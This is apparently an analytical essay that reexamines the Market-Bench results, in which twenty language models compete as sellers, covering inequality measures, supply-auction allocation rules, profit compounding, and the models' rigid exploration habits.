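| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.07 rising to 0.21 |

The four leading models hold 31 percent of the wealth, 52 percent of the revenue and 73 percent of the profit. Wealth looks the most equal because it includes the 22,500 each seller started with. Profit excludes this money, so it shows most clearly who gained from trading. Measured by HHI, profit was as concentrated as if just under six sellers had split it equally.

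No model has a monopoly by any of these measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro has 10 percent of the wealth, 20 percent of the revenue and 31 percent of the profit. "Winner-take-most" describes profit well. It describes revenue less well, since the other sixteen models still have almost half, and it describes wealth poorly.

### Two reported figures that do not fit together

The reported HHI and top-four share probably describe different things. If the four largest sellers hold 23 percent between them, as they do early in the run, no other seller can hold more than their average of 5.75 percent. The HHI is then highest when about seventeen sellers hold 5.75 percent each, which gives just under 0.058, but Zheng and colleagues report at least 0.08. By the end, a top-four share of 33 percent would allow an HHI of up to 0.083, which only reaches the bottom of the reported range.

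The paper also reports that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rose from about 0.13 to 0.45. If this coefficient and the HHI describe the same quantity, the HHI for twenty sellers equals 1 plus the square of the coefficient, all divided by 20. A coefficient of 0.45 then gives an HHI of 0.060, also well below the reported range.

The most likely explanation is that the Gini coefficient, the coefficient of variation and the top-four share measure wealth, while the HHI measures sales. Zheng and colleagues call the rise in the Gini coefficient a rise in "wealth inequality". Their final top-four share of 0.33 is close to the 0.31 calculated for wealth, and the revenue HHI of 0.097 falls within their HHI range. They say they compute the indices from transaction outcomes but publish no formulas, so this explanation is an inference.

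If it is right, the top-four share understates how unequal the market became, because including the starting money lowers it. The steady HHI would also mean that sales were concentrated in the first step and stayed that way, while wealth became more unequal as the profits from those sales accumulated.

The Gini coefficients may also reflect the unreported spread between runs. The coefficient for wealth is 0.14 when calculated from the average results, but the reported final value is 0.21. Averaging across runs can lower the coefficient. If two sellers finish with 30 and 10 in one run and with 10 and 30 in the next, each run has a coefficient of 0.25, but both sellers average 20, so the coefficient of the averages is zero. Some of the leading positions in Market-Bench may therefore have gone to different models in different runs. The difference could also arise if the reported coefficient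 counts only cash, not stock.

### Inactive sellers and changing ranks

During a run, the active ratio, which is the share of sellers that take part in the market, fell towards 0.4, or about eight of the twenty. Zheng and colleagues read this as many agents becoming "effectively inactive under scarcity". Only Qwen3 30B-A3B has a fill rate of zero over the whole experiment, so the other inactive sellers must have sold something in other steps or other runs. Some had traded at first before becoming inactive.

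The mobility index stayed high, with agents moving several places in the ranking per step. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the order could still change even as inequality grew. This seems to conflict with their statement that a few models gained an early advantage and kept it, but both can be true if most of the movement was lower in the ranking.

The averages make that plausible. The eighth-placed seller earned 2,444 and the fifteenth 1,022, a gap of only 1,422 across eight sellers. In its sample reply, GPT-4o priced the Veblen good 500 above the reserve price. Three extra sales at that markup would have lifted the fifteenth-placed seller past the eighth. They would not have changed o3's rank, because it needed another 12,736 to catch Gemini 2.5 Flash. An index that counts places treats swaps among sellers with almost equal profits the same as a change of leader, so high mobility is weak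 evidence that the weaker sellers could still catch up.

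## How the supply auction leaves most sellers without stock

A Market-Bench seller has nothing to sell until it wins goods in the supply auction, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the split between sellers mainly to this stage. In their account, a seller that fails to win stock cannot make up for it with good prices or slogans. The auction rules make large differences between sellers likely, but sellers with similar auction scores earned very different profits, so the auction can explain only part of the split.

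### Why bidders offer less than the goods are worth

The supply auction is a first-price sealed-bid auction, so sellers bid without seeing one another's offers. When the supplier sells many identical units this way, economists also call it a pay-as-bid auction.

A unit of stock is worth its resale price to a seller. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's markup of 50%, a commodity with a reserve price of 50 would be worth 75, so a seller that bid 75 would gain nothing by winning. A lower bid leaves a wider margin but wins less often. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in a market where AI agents buy and resell partly finished tasks. Economists call bidding below one's valuation "shading".

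Suppose a seller values the commodity at 75 and thinks that a bid of 51 has a 20 percent chance of winning, a bid of 58 a 60 percent chance, and a bid of 66 a 90 percent chance. Its expected profits per unit are 4.8, 10.2 and 8.1, so the bid of 58 is best. But the seller has to guess these chances, because they depend on what rivals bid.

Theory gives an exact answer in a simple case, where there is one item and each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. With two bidders, if the rival always bids half its valuation, its bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. A bid of b (up to 50) then wins with probability b/50, and a bidder with valuation v has an expected profit of

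(v − b) × b / 50

With two bidders, a bidder's expected profit is highest when they bid half their valuation, if the rival does the same. With n bidders, the best bid is (n − 1)/n of the valuation, which is 95 percent for twenty bidders. The formula does not apply directly to Market-Bench, where many units are on sale and budgets are limited, but it shows how competition pushes bids closer to valuations.

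Language models differ widely in how well they solve this problem. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far bids strayed from the theoretical ones, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The reconstructed error for human bidders was 24.8 percent in first-price auctions and 5.6 percent in second-price auctions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made larger errors in first-price auctions. The small Llama-3-8B made errors several times larger than people's, while the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly the theoretical amounts. This fits the Market-Bench ranking, in which the top three models were reasoning models.

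Shah and colleagues told the bidders in these auctions what the item was worth to them. Bidding in Market-Bench is harder in one respect, because a seller has to estimate the resale price. All the sellers face the same buyers, so a good is worth about the same to each seller, and the highest bidder is likely to be the one that overestimated its value most. Economists call this the winner's curse. In first-price auctions where the value is shared and uncertain, the reconstructed human error rises to 47.6 percent.

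### One good, twenty bidders

Suppose 200 units of a single commodity are on offer at a reserve price of 50. Two sellers ask for 110 units each at 51, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in its sample bid. The other eighteen ask for 110 units each at 50.

The program fills the two bids at 51 first. A random tie-break gives one of these sellers its full 110 units, and the other gets the remaining 90. The eighteen sellers who bid 50, about 2 percent less, get nothing and cannot trade in this good.

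If the two winners resell at 75, they make a profit of 24 per unit, or 2,640 and 2,160 in total. If they had bid 50 like everyone else, each of the twenty sellers could have expected ten units and a profit of 250. Paying 1 more per unit therefore raised their expected profit almost tenfold, from 250 to 2,400.

The bid price determines which sellers win stock, but so few win because the orders are large. If all twenty sellers each bid 50 for 110 units, the tie-break would still give the whole supply to only two of them. If each asked for ten units instead, all twenty would get ten, whether they bid 50 or 51.

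Budgets limit how much of the supply one seller can buy. In the first step, a single seller can afford the whole supply of any of the cheaper goods (commodity and standard), but it takes at least three sellers to buy out a luxury good and at least five to buy out the Veblen good.

### How a losing bidder can recover

The bids above would not decide the allocation if they came in the first of the two bidding rounds. If one of the eighteen losing sellers raises its bid to 52 in the second round while all the other sellers repeat theirs, it gets all 110 units, for 5,720. The two sellers who bid 51 then compete for the remaining 90 units, and the tie-break leaves one of them with none.

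But the other losing sellers can reason the same way. If all eighteen bid 52, the two at 51 are outbid and two of the eighteen win at random. The second-round bids are also sealed, so no seller can respond to them. A seller might do better by switching to a good that fewer rivals want.

A seller can recover only if it knows that it is losing. Zheng and colleagues do not show whether the second prompt includes rivals' bids, and the public market history does not include auction bids. A seller that loses in the second round still has all its money and can try again in the next step.

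Gemp and colleagues tested a simple rule for learning from such results: the agent raises its bid by a fixed percentage after a loss and lowers it after a win. With a step of about 10 percent, a seller that lost with a bid of 50 would next bid 55. They compared the rule with a standard reinforcement learning method that judges each profit against a running average. As competition grew, even winning bids earned less than the average, so the method treated them as mistakes and learned to bid too low. In a simulated market for news research, agents using the simple rule completed 73 percent of tasks, against 40 percent for the other method. A language model could make the same error as its margins shrink, and the models in Market-Bench have only six steps in which to detect it.

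Bidders who learn well should end up offering almost the same price. In *Learning in Repeated Multi-Unit Pay-As-Bid Auctions*, Galgana and Golrezaei (2023) prove that when bidders don't randomize and none could gain by changing only its own bids (a pure Nash equilibrium), the winning bids differ by at most the smallest permitted price step. In their simulations of learning bidders, the winning bids and the highest losing bids converged to nearly the same value, even where no such equilibrium existed. A 1-unit difference between winning and losing bids is therefore realistic, and a tie-break may decide the result among equally good bidders.

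### Auction scores and profit

Bid efficiency combines success in the auction with the price paid:

bid efficiency = (units won / units requested) × (reserve value of units won / amount paid)

In the example, the seller that won all 110 units scores 1 × 5,500/5,610, or 0.98. The one that won 90 scores 0.80, about the same as the two Gemini models in the experiment. The other eighteen score zero. The measure does not reflect how much a seller bought, because a seller that requested five units and got them at the reserve price would score a perfect 1.

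Zheng and colleagues report that profit has a rank correlation of 0.68 with bid efficiency, 0.88 with fill rate and −0.88 with stockout rate. They take this as evidence that success in buying stock separates the more profitable sellers from the less profitable ones.

The last two correlations are one finding. For every model in the table, the fill rate and the stockout rate add up to between 0.985 and 1. A purchase attempt either succeeds or fails, so a seller that ranks high on one must rank low on the other.

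The correlation between fill rate and profit is also nearly arithmetic, because a seller that serves almost no demand cannot earn much. Fill rate is therefore better understood as a step toward profit than as an independent cause of it. Sales do not guarantee a profit, however. ERNIE 4.5 21B sold roughly 15,000 worth of goods over six steps and lost 58.

Bid efficiency is more informative, because it describes what happened before the goods went on sale. But its correlation with profit depends heavily on the top models. When recalculated from the published averages, the correlation falls from 0.68 to 0.48 without the top three models, and to 0.23 among the fourteen lowest earners, a sample so small that 0.23 could easily be due to chance. Causation may also run in both directions, since money earned early helps a seller win later auctions.

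### Goods that nobody bought

The supplier probably had goods left over, so scarcity is a weaker explanation for the sellers' failures. Over six steps, it offered goods worth 1.8 million at reserve prices. The sellers' total revenue, estimated from profits and margins, was about 1.08 million, and about 960,000 of that covered what they had paid for the goods. Bids below the reserve price can't win, so the goods that reached buyers were worth at most about 960,000 at reserve prices, a little over half of the supply.

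The sellers held some of the rest as stock, but their combined wealth at the end of an average run was only 569,000. Even if all of that wealth had been in unsold goods, about 270,000 worth would never have left the supplier. These figures are rough, but the true amount left with the supplier is probably higher, since the sellers are unlikely to have finished with no cash.

Many sellers therefore seem to have gone without stock while some stock was still available at the reserve price. They may have bid on the same few goods, bid for too little stock, or submitted bids that the program rejected. A seller that lost one auction could perhaps have bought stock in another without outbidding anyone.

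### Bids that did not count

Qwen3 30B-A3B, a small model from Alibaba, never placed a valid bid. Zheng and colleagues describe this as a case where one formatting error shuts a model out of the market.

Two of Qwen3 30B-A3B's other scores suggest that formatting was not the whole problem. Its slogans had an ordinary match score of 0.677, so the program evidently had slogans to score. Its order stability index, which compares how much a seller's orders and sales vary from step to step, was 0.796. By the published formula, a seller with no orders and no sales would score 1, so the program seems to have recorded the model's orders and then rejected them, perhaps because they exceeded the model's budget or fell below the reserve price.

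These failures call for different remedies. If a reply is unreadable, the harness can ask the model to try again or force the output into the right format. If a bid is over budget, the program could trim it. A readable bid that is within budget but too low reflects poor judgment about the market, which no change to the software around the model would fix.

Market-Bench gives all three mistakes the same penalty. In the second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro's overspend of 0.2 percent would have received the same penalty as submitting gibberish. These mistakes can also persist, because a seller that never wins has the same funds and empty inventory in every step, and at temperature 0 a model tends to give the same answer to a similar prompt.

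Without a count of rejected bids, it is hard to tell how much of the gap between sellers comes from arithmetic and formatting errors. An average bid efficiency of about 0.17 could come from a seller that won a sixth of its order at the reserve price in every step, or from one that won everything in one step and had its bids rejected in the other five.

### Serving more buyers for less money

o3 had the highest fill rate but a margin of only 9.7 percent, against 16.7 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every 100 it spent on the goods it sold, o3 took in about 111, while Pro took in 120 and Flash 123. With Flash's margin, o3 would have earned about 26,000 on the same revenue instead of 13,368.

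A high fill rate does not necessarily mean high sales, and o3's sales were well below Pro's. Fill rate counts units, so selling one commodity counts as much as selling one Veblen good with a reserve price forty times higher.

The bid efficiency scores are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that o3 bid aggressively, but do not prove it. Neither part of the formula can exceed 1, so o3's score of 0.70 means it paid at most 43 percent above reserve prices on average. The same calculation gives a limit of 26 percent for the Gemini models. But o3 may instead have paid little and lost part of its orders, then priced its goods low in the shop.

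Margins also explain much of the difference lower in the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 9.2 times as much profit as InternLM2.5 20B despite a slightly lower bid efficiency. Its estimated revenue was only 1.8 times as high, but its margin was 5.1 times as high. Margins fell across the market during the run, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to growing competition.

### Whether buying stock is a threshold skill

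Zheng and colleagues conclude that scarcity turns procurement into "a threshold skill". The allocation rule does create a threshold whenever bidders want more of a good than the supplier has. Sellers that bid above a cut-off price get their full orders, and those that bid below it get nothing. Some sellers that bid exactly the cut-off price may get all or part of their orders.

But the cut-off applies to one good in one step, and it depends on what rivals bid. A run contains 48 such auctions, eight in each of six steps. If each had two winners drawn at random from the twenty sellers, a seller would win about five on average and have only a 0.6 percent chance of winning none. The rule alone would make each auction unequal but would spread the stock widely over a run. For the same sellers to go without stock throughout, something must make them lose repeatedly, such as consistently low bids,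 invalid bids or a lack of money.

The results also don't establish a skill threshold, meaning a level of ability above which sellers generally succeed. The three leaders stand apart in bid efficiency, but Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Phi-4 scored much like ERNIE 4.5 300B and InternLM2.5 20B and still earned between five and ten times as much. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a seller needs stock to make a profit, and that the size of the profit then depends heavily on what the seller pays and charges.

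### Other ways to divide the goods

A different allocation rule could remove the all-or-nothing result. The table applies five rules to the example, in which two sellers bid 51, eighteen bid 50 and each of the twenty asks for 110 of the 200 units.

| Rule | Each of the two sellers at 51 | The eighteen sellers at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest price first, random tie-breaks (Market-Bench) | 110 or 90 | Nothing |
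| Highest price first, ties shared in proportion to orders | 100 | Nothing |
| All valid bids share in proportion to orders | 10 | 10 each |
| 35 percent cap per seller, random tie-breaks | 70 | 60 for one, nothing for the rest |
| 35 percent cap per seller, ties shared in proportion to orders | 70 | 3 or 4 each |

The 35 percent cap comes from the U.S. Treasury's auctions of government debt. According to the Treasury's *Auction Rules & Process FAQs*, no competitive bidder may receive more than 35 percent of an offering, and bidders at the cut-off rate share what is left in proportion to their bids. In Market-Bench, such a cap would guarantee only that each good that sells out has at least three winners. Guaranteeing a share for all twenty sellers would take a cap of 5 percent.

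Sharing everything in proportion to orders gives the most equal result in the table, but it rewards sellers for asking for more than they need. *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, a study of one supplier with several retailers, shows that many allocation rules have this flaw. Lariviere and Cachon (1999), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity*, found that proportional sharing may have no equilibrium, in which case a retailer can justify any order above its real needs. They also found that uniform allocation leads retailers to order what they want. This rule gives everyone an equal share, except that retailers who want less than that get only what they ordered and the others divide the remainder.

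Orders grew in this way when the European Central Bank (ECB) lent money to banks at a fixed rate and divided it in proportion to their requests. According to the ECB's *Bidding behaviour of counterparties in the Eurosystem's regular open market operations* (2001), banks asked for 8,491 billion euros on June 6, 2000, more than 100 times what they needed. The three largest bidders that May had multiplied their requests by an average of 31 in less than a year, and none of them had previously been among the top thirty. The ECB then switched to filling the bids with the highest interest rates first.

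Market-Bench sellers would have less room than the banks to inflate their orders, because a seller must be able to pay for its whole order, while the banks needed collateral only for the money they received. With equal starting funds, the sellers could all inflate to the same degree in the first step. Later, a richer seller could order more and so claim a larger share.

Proportional sharing might also change which models earn the most. *Cognitive Hierarchy in Capacity Allocation Games* tested the rule on people playing retailers for real money. Profits rose with a player's ability to reason about the others up to a point, then fell. If language models behaved the same way, the best strategic reasoners would not earn the most.

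## Why early winners stay ahead

The supply auction can leave most sellers without stock in any one step, but that alone would not keep the same sellers ahead for six steps. Zheng and colleagues argue that the lead lasts because a seller that wins stock early earns money for later bids, while one that fails early suffers "revenue starvation" and struggles to recover.

Two other explanations could also account for a similar ranking. The agents may settle into habits after the first step and repeat an early success or mistake. Or some models may be consistently better traders, and win in the sixth step for the same reason they won in the first. The explanations are compatible, because reinvested profit enlarges any gap that habits or ability create.

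### Reinvested profit

If a seller reinvests its profit, its money grows according to this formula:

funds next step = funds × (1 + share spent × return on spending)

For example, a seller with 20,000 might spend half on stock and resell it for 20 percent more than it cost. Its funds grow by 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, to 22,000. If it again spends half its funds and earns 20 percent on the stock, it has 24,200 after the next step.

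The published averages give a rough value for each part of the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished an average run with 59,089, or 2.63 times its starting money, which is equivalent to steady growth of about 17 percent a step over six steps. The same calculation gives 5 percent a step for GPT-4o, which finished with 30,119, and 1 percent for the median seller, which finished with 24,148.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's profit margin of 16.7 percent means a 20 percent return on its spending. Dividing a seller's growth by its return gives the share of its funds that it spent, in a typical step, on goods it later sold.

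| Seller | Growth per step | Return on spending | Share of funds spent | Bid efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 20% | 87% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 58% | 0.80 |
| o3 | 8% | 11% | 75% | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 19% | 35% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 13% | 38% | 0.45 |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 12% | 40% | 0.39 |
| Median seller | 1% | 5% | 24% | 0.24 |

Sonnet 4.5 earned almost the same return on its spending as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it spent a much smaller share of its funds. If it had spent 87 percent of its funds at the same return, they would have grown by 16 percent per step.

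Reinvestment explains only part of the leaders' profit, even if their funds compounded steadily. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned its 17 percent on the original 22,500 in every step and set the profits aside, it would have made about 23,600 instead of 36,589, so reinvestment would account for roughly a third of its profit. The same calculation lowers GPT-4o's profit by about 900 and the median seller's by about 50. Without any reinvestment, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have earned nearly fifteen times as much as the median seller, so something else must have caused most of the gap.

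It is also uncertain how steadily the profits compounded. With steady growth of 17 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro would earn about 3,900 in the first step and 8,800 in the sixth, and its average profit per step would be 3.7 times the standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues report a ratio of 2.75, so its profits varied somewhat more than steady growth would produce. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, steady compounding would give a ratio of 4.6, but the reported ratio is 1.57. Compounding may explain part of that variation, but random good and bad steps could produce the same ratios.

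### Why growth cannot stay exponential

At its average rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro would hold about 295,000 after sixteen steps, almost enough to buy everything the supplier offers at reserve prices. But however rich the sellers become, the supplier offers only 1,000 units and the buyers want only 950. A seller also appears in only about 60 percent of the buyers' consideration sets, so it cannot sell to the other buyers at any price.

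Once a seller can't find more stock to buy or more customers to serve, its money grows by a fixed amount each step. Suppose a seller starts with 22,500 and can invest at most 20,000 in stock at a time, at a return of 20 percent, so it earns 4,000 per step. Its funds grow by 18 percent in the first step, but after six steps it has 46,500, and another 4,000 adds less than 9 percent. In the formula, the share of funds spent falls as funds rise.

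The return on spending can also fall, as it did for many sellers when margins shrank during the run. The sellers' combined funds rise from 1.5 times the reserve value of one step's supply at the start of a run to 1.9 times by the end of an average run. If they bid that extra money on the same goods, they push up their own costs. A seller that spends 87 percent of its funds at a return of 10 percent instead of 20 grows by less than 9 percent a step.

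### Most losing sellers still had money

The main objection to "revenue starvation" is that the losing sellers did not run out of money. On average, nineteen of the twenty models finished with at least as much as they started with, and the other, ERNIE 4.5 21B, was only 58 short. Losing an auction costs nothing, so a seller that wins no stock in the first step can make the same bids again in the second.

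Zheng and colleagues also chart each model's funds at the end of each step, averaged over the ten runs. In the caption, they write that a few models "compound capital" and many "remain near break-even". If starvation were common, many of the averages would fall well below the starting level.

A losing seller becomes poorer relative to the winners, who can outbid it, but the winners didn't have enough money to buy the whole supply. The three leading models finished with about 143,600 between them, which would buy less than half of one step's supply at reserve prices. If they had bought all the commodities and standard goods, worth 80,000, the other sellers could still have competed for luxury and Veblen goods, which a seller with 22,500 could afford.

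The final totals count unsold stock at cost, so a seller could have been wealthy but short of cash. The paper's inventory efficiency index, which compares the units a seller sold with its average stock, allows a rough estimate of how much wealth was held in stock. If unsold goods cost as much per unit as the goods that sold, the median seller held about 5,500 in stock and around three-quarters of its wealth in cash. By this estimate, ten of the fourteen lowest earners held less than 7,000 in stock. The other four held between 12,000 and 19,000, enough to limit their bids, though their problem would be that they bought goods that did not sell, not that they failed to win stock. The estimate is crude. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it gives 61,000, more than the model's final wealth, so Flash's leftover goods must have been cheaper than the goods it sold.

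The reported risk-adjusted returns make it unlikely that the typical seller lost most of its money in some runs and did well in others, a pattern that averages could also hide. Qwen2.5 32B, in tenth place, earned about 300 a step with a standard deviation of about 540. Even a step three standard deviations below its average would have cost it only 1,300, or 6 percent of its starting money.

The budget rule is a better argument that money matters. The program counts every bid at full cost, so a seller can bid all its funds, win a quarter of its order and finish with three-quarters of its money unspent. In the table above, the share of funds spent is close to bid efficiency for every seller except Gemini 2.5 Flash, as one would expect if most sellers bid nearly everything they had and won only part of it. If so, extra money would have let them place larger orders. But their success rate was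 already low when all sellers had equal funds, so a lack of money cannot have caused it.

### Habits formed after the first step

Zheng and colleagues found that the agents' behavior changed most between the first step and the second. They concluded that after this "entry shock" the agents mostly made small adjustments and explored little. Part of the apparent shock comes from the measurement, because the program sets the order stability index to 1 in the first step, when there is nothing to compare, and the index drops as soon as a second value exists.

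The change in slogans is better evidence. The match between slogans and buyer personas shifted most after the first step and then stabilized. The slogans started out varied but were tightly clustered by the last step, having moved towards wording that suits both the ethical and the hype buyers, the two types most sensitive to slogans. No seller specialized in one type of buyer. In the published version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues describe the result as "a safe mimicry equilibrium", in which the agents copied one another instead of working out what buyers wanted.

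Slogans cannot explain why the leaders stayed ahead, because all the sellers ended up with similar ones and match scores had little connection with profit. A harmful bidding habit is a more plausible explanation. An agent can copy successful slogans and retail prices from the market history, but not successful bids, so a seller that keeps losing must experiment with bids on its own.

Several studies have tested how willing language models are to experiment. Most use a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The player has to balance exploring (trying options to learn about them) against exploiting (choosing the option that looks best so far).

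Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search for gold by choosing between two planets. Each model played 200 games of 100 choices. When both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time, people in an earlier experiment divided their choices about evenly. At temperature 0, the models chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time in 90 to 97 percent of the games. After a failure, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets only 3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 9 percent of the time.

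If a Market-Bench seller were as reluctant to change a losing strategy as DeepSeek and Gemini were, it would have an 86 percent chance of repeating it in all five later steps. The comparison is loose, because a bid involves many goods, prices and quantities, whereas Wang and colleagues had the models choose between two planets. They also limited the models to one token of output, so the models could not reason before choosing. Rigid behavior did little harm when one planet was clearly better. With payoffs of 75 and 25 percent, the models chose the better planet at least 95 percent of the time at temperature 0.

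The damage is greater when the options are close. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, asked a model to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, which answered correctly 60 and 50 percent of the time. The model made 50 choices, seeing the earlier results each time. In 30 runs each of GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, the number of times the model chose the better peer clustered near 0 and 50. The models usually committed to one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that gives a bonus to less-tested options mostly settled on the better peer.

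This result bears on whether the sellers in Market-Bench form two groups. The runs of each model had the same odds and instructions, yet early luck divided them into two clusters. Habits could therefore empty the middle of the distribution, which steady compounding cannot easily do. Instructions may not fix the problem. In larger experiments by Choi and colleagues, models explicitly prompted to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose peers at random.

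Giving an agent more options does not necessarily make it explore more. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the smallest Gemma 2 model tried only 40 percent of ten actions on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. A Market-Bench seller that explored so little might never bid on some of the eight goods, even when rivals had left them unsold. Training for higher rewards can make this worse. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that models trained on bandit tasks earned more overall but permanently abandoned the best option more often than the same model did before training.

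Part of the early winners' lasting lead could come from how short the market runs are. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), models played 300 rounds with four options whose payoffs changed over time. They committed too heavily at first, with a peak around round 50, and adjusted once they had seen enough evidence of change. A standard bandit algorithm had a similar early peak. A model that needs dozens of rounds to reconsider will look completely fixed in a six-step market.

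Some rigid behavior does not depend on early results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play ten rounds of a game in which four players contribute to a shared pot. Human contributions fall over the rounds as players learn that others are giving less than they could. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo concludes that each model uses a fixed depth of strategic reasoning throughout the game. Four of the Market-Bench sellers are Qwen 2.5 models, and their average profits ranged from 335 to 3,402. If their bidding is similarly fixed, they began with their losing strategies rather than adopting them after a bad first step.

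### Lasting differences between models

Other experiments find stable differences between models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. After cooperating and being betrayed, the Anthropic model cooperated again 63 percent of the time, the OpenAI model 47 percent and the Google model 9 percent. Shah and colleagues found that in second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much.

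*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) studied double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, and found large differences between model families and between buyers and sellers. Market-Bench agents play both roles, so a model could be strong in one and weak in the other.

Changing the model behind the agents can affect both their wealth and their economic mobility. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated 100 agents who worked, shopped and ran businesses in a Nepalese town. In nine matched pairs of runs, they replaced the Qwen model behind every agent with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Median wealth fell by 23 percent, and 62 percent more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on economic outcomes, though six matched pairs may have been too few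 to detect a modest one.

In Market-Bench, a lasting difference between models may not reflect skill, because each model should make nearly the same opening bid in every run. If one model happens to bid 51 for a good on which the other nineteen bid 50, it can win that good in all ten runs. Those wins would all come from the same lucky bid against the same rivals. Different rivals or a differently worded prompt might favor another model.

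The repetition is not perfect. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent identical prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24 percent of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. Slight changes to the prompt raised these figures to 57 and 27 percent. Market-Bench prompts change from the second step on because random tie-breaks and buyers give sellers different results. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that small differences at temperature 0 build up over successive turns. According to *M-GATE* (2026), some reasoning models do not support temperature 0, so the setting may not have applied to every model in the market.

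Roughly half of the variation in final totals, measured as squared spread, seems to have come from differences that lasted across runs, while the rest changed from run to run. The twenty average final totals have a relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.33. If every run had gone the same way, the spread within each run would also be 0.33, but Zheng and colleagues report 0.45 at the end of a run. Independent sources of variation add up by their squares, and 0.33² is about half of 0.45². The share of lasting differences would be larger if the reported figure counts only cash, because differences in unsold stock would then add to it.

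### How unequal lucky sellers could become

Identical sellers can also end up with very different amounts of money. In 1931, the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size, which is now called Gibrat's law. If growth is also random, some firms have a run of good luck, and their gains compound. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes this multiplicative growth as one basis of several models in which strong inequality emerges among traders without anyone building it in.

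The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that all sellers have the same average return and that each seller's return varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of σ. Multiplying growth factors is the same as adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent terms add up. After T steps, the logarithm of a seller's funds therefore has a standard deviation of about σ√T, and the relative spread of funds is

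√(exp(σ²T) − 1)

With σ at 0.175 and T at 6, this gives 0.45, which matches the reported figure. So identical sellers whose returns vary by about 17.5 percentage points a step would become as unequal as the sellers in Market-Bench.

Random growth of this size would also produce results close to the other reported measures. In a large market, the Gini coefficient would be 0.24, compared with the reported 0.21. The richest fifth of sellers would hold 34 percent of the money, compared with the reported 33 percent for the top four of twenty. The distribution would have one peak and a long right tail, much like that of the published profits. These market-wide measures therefore cannot show that some models trade better than others.

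But luck alone does not explain the ten-run averages. If the sellers were identical and each run independent, good and bad runs would partly cancel out, and the spread of the averages would be 0.14 (0.45/√10) rather than the actual 0.33. The luckiest of twenty identical sellers would average about 36,000, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 59,089 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48,604. Their lead must come from something that recurred across runs, whether skill or an opening bid that worked well against these rivals.

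The required luck is also implausibly large. With average growth of 4 percent a step, a standard deviation of 17.5 points would make losses of more than 13 percent common, but a failed bid in Market-Bench costs nothing. The risk-adjusted returns imply that no seller's profit varied by more than about 9 percent of its funds from step to step. If all twenty sellers varied that much, the final spread would be about 0.22.

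Inequality grew faster than luck alone would predict, but more slowly than if differences in the sellers' profits were fixed. The sellers start with equal funds, so the lowest reported spread, 0.13, presumably describes the end of the first step. If luck at each later step were independent and equally large, the spread would rise to about 0.32. If every seller repeated its first-step profit, the spread would rise to about 0.64, or to about 0.9 with reinvestment. The reported spread of 0.45 suggests that early success partly carried over to later steps. However, the first step may be unusual because the agents had no sales history when they set their prices.

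### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing simulation could run four experiments with only small code changes. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause.

| Experiment | Reinvested profit | Early habits | Lasting differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset every seller to 22,500 and no stock after each step | The leaders' profits stop growing | The same sellers lead throughout a run, but the leaders vary between runs | The same models lead in every run |
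| Swap two sellers' money and stock midway | The lead goes with the money | The lead stays with the agent that kept its sales history | The lead stays with the model |
| Fill the market with twenty copies of one model | Early luck grows into a large gap | The copies split into lasting winners and losers | Little inequality beyond ordinary luck |
| Give sellers random, unequal starting funds | Richer starters earn more | First-step results matter more than funds | The model matters more than funds |

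Resetting the funds would show how much reinvestment contributes. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's profit compounds steadily, the reset should lower it from about 36,600 to 23,600. If the profit stays close to 36,600, the extra money was not helping.

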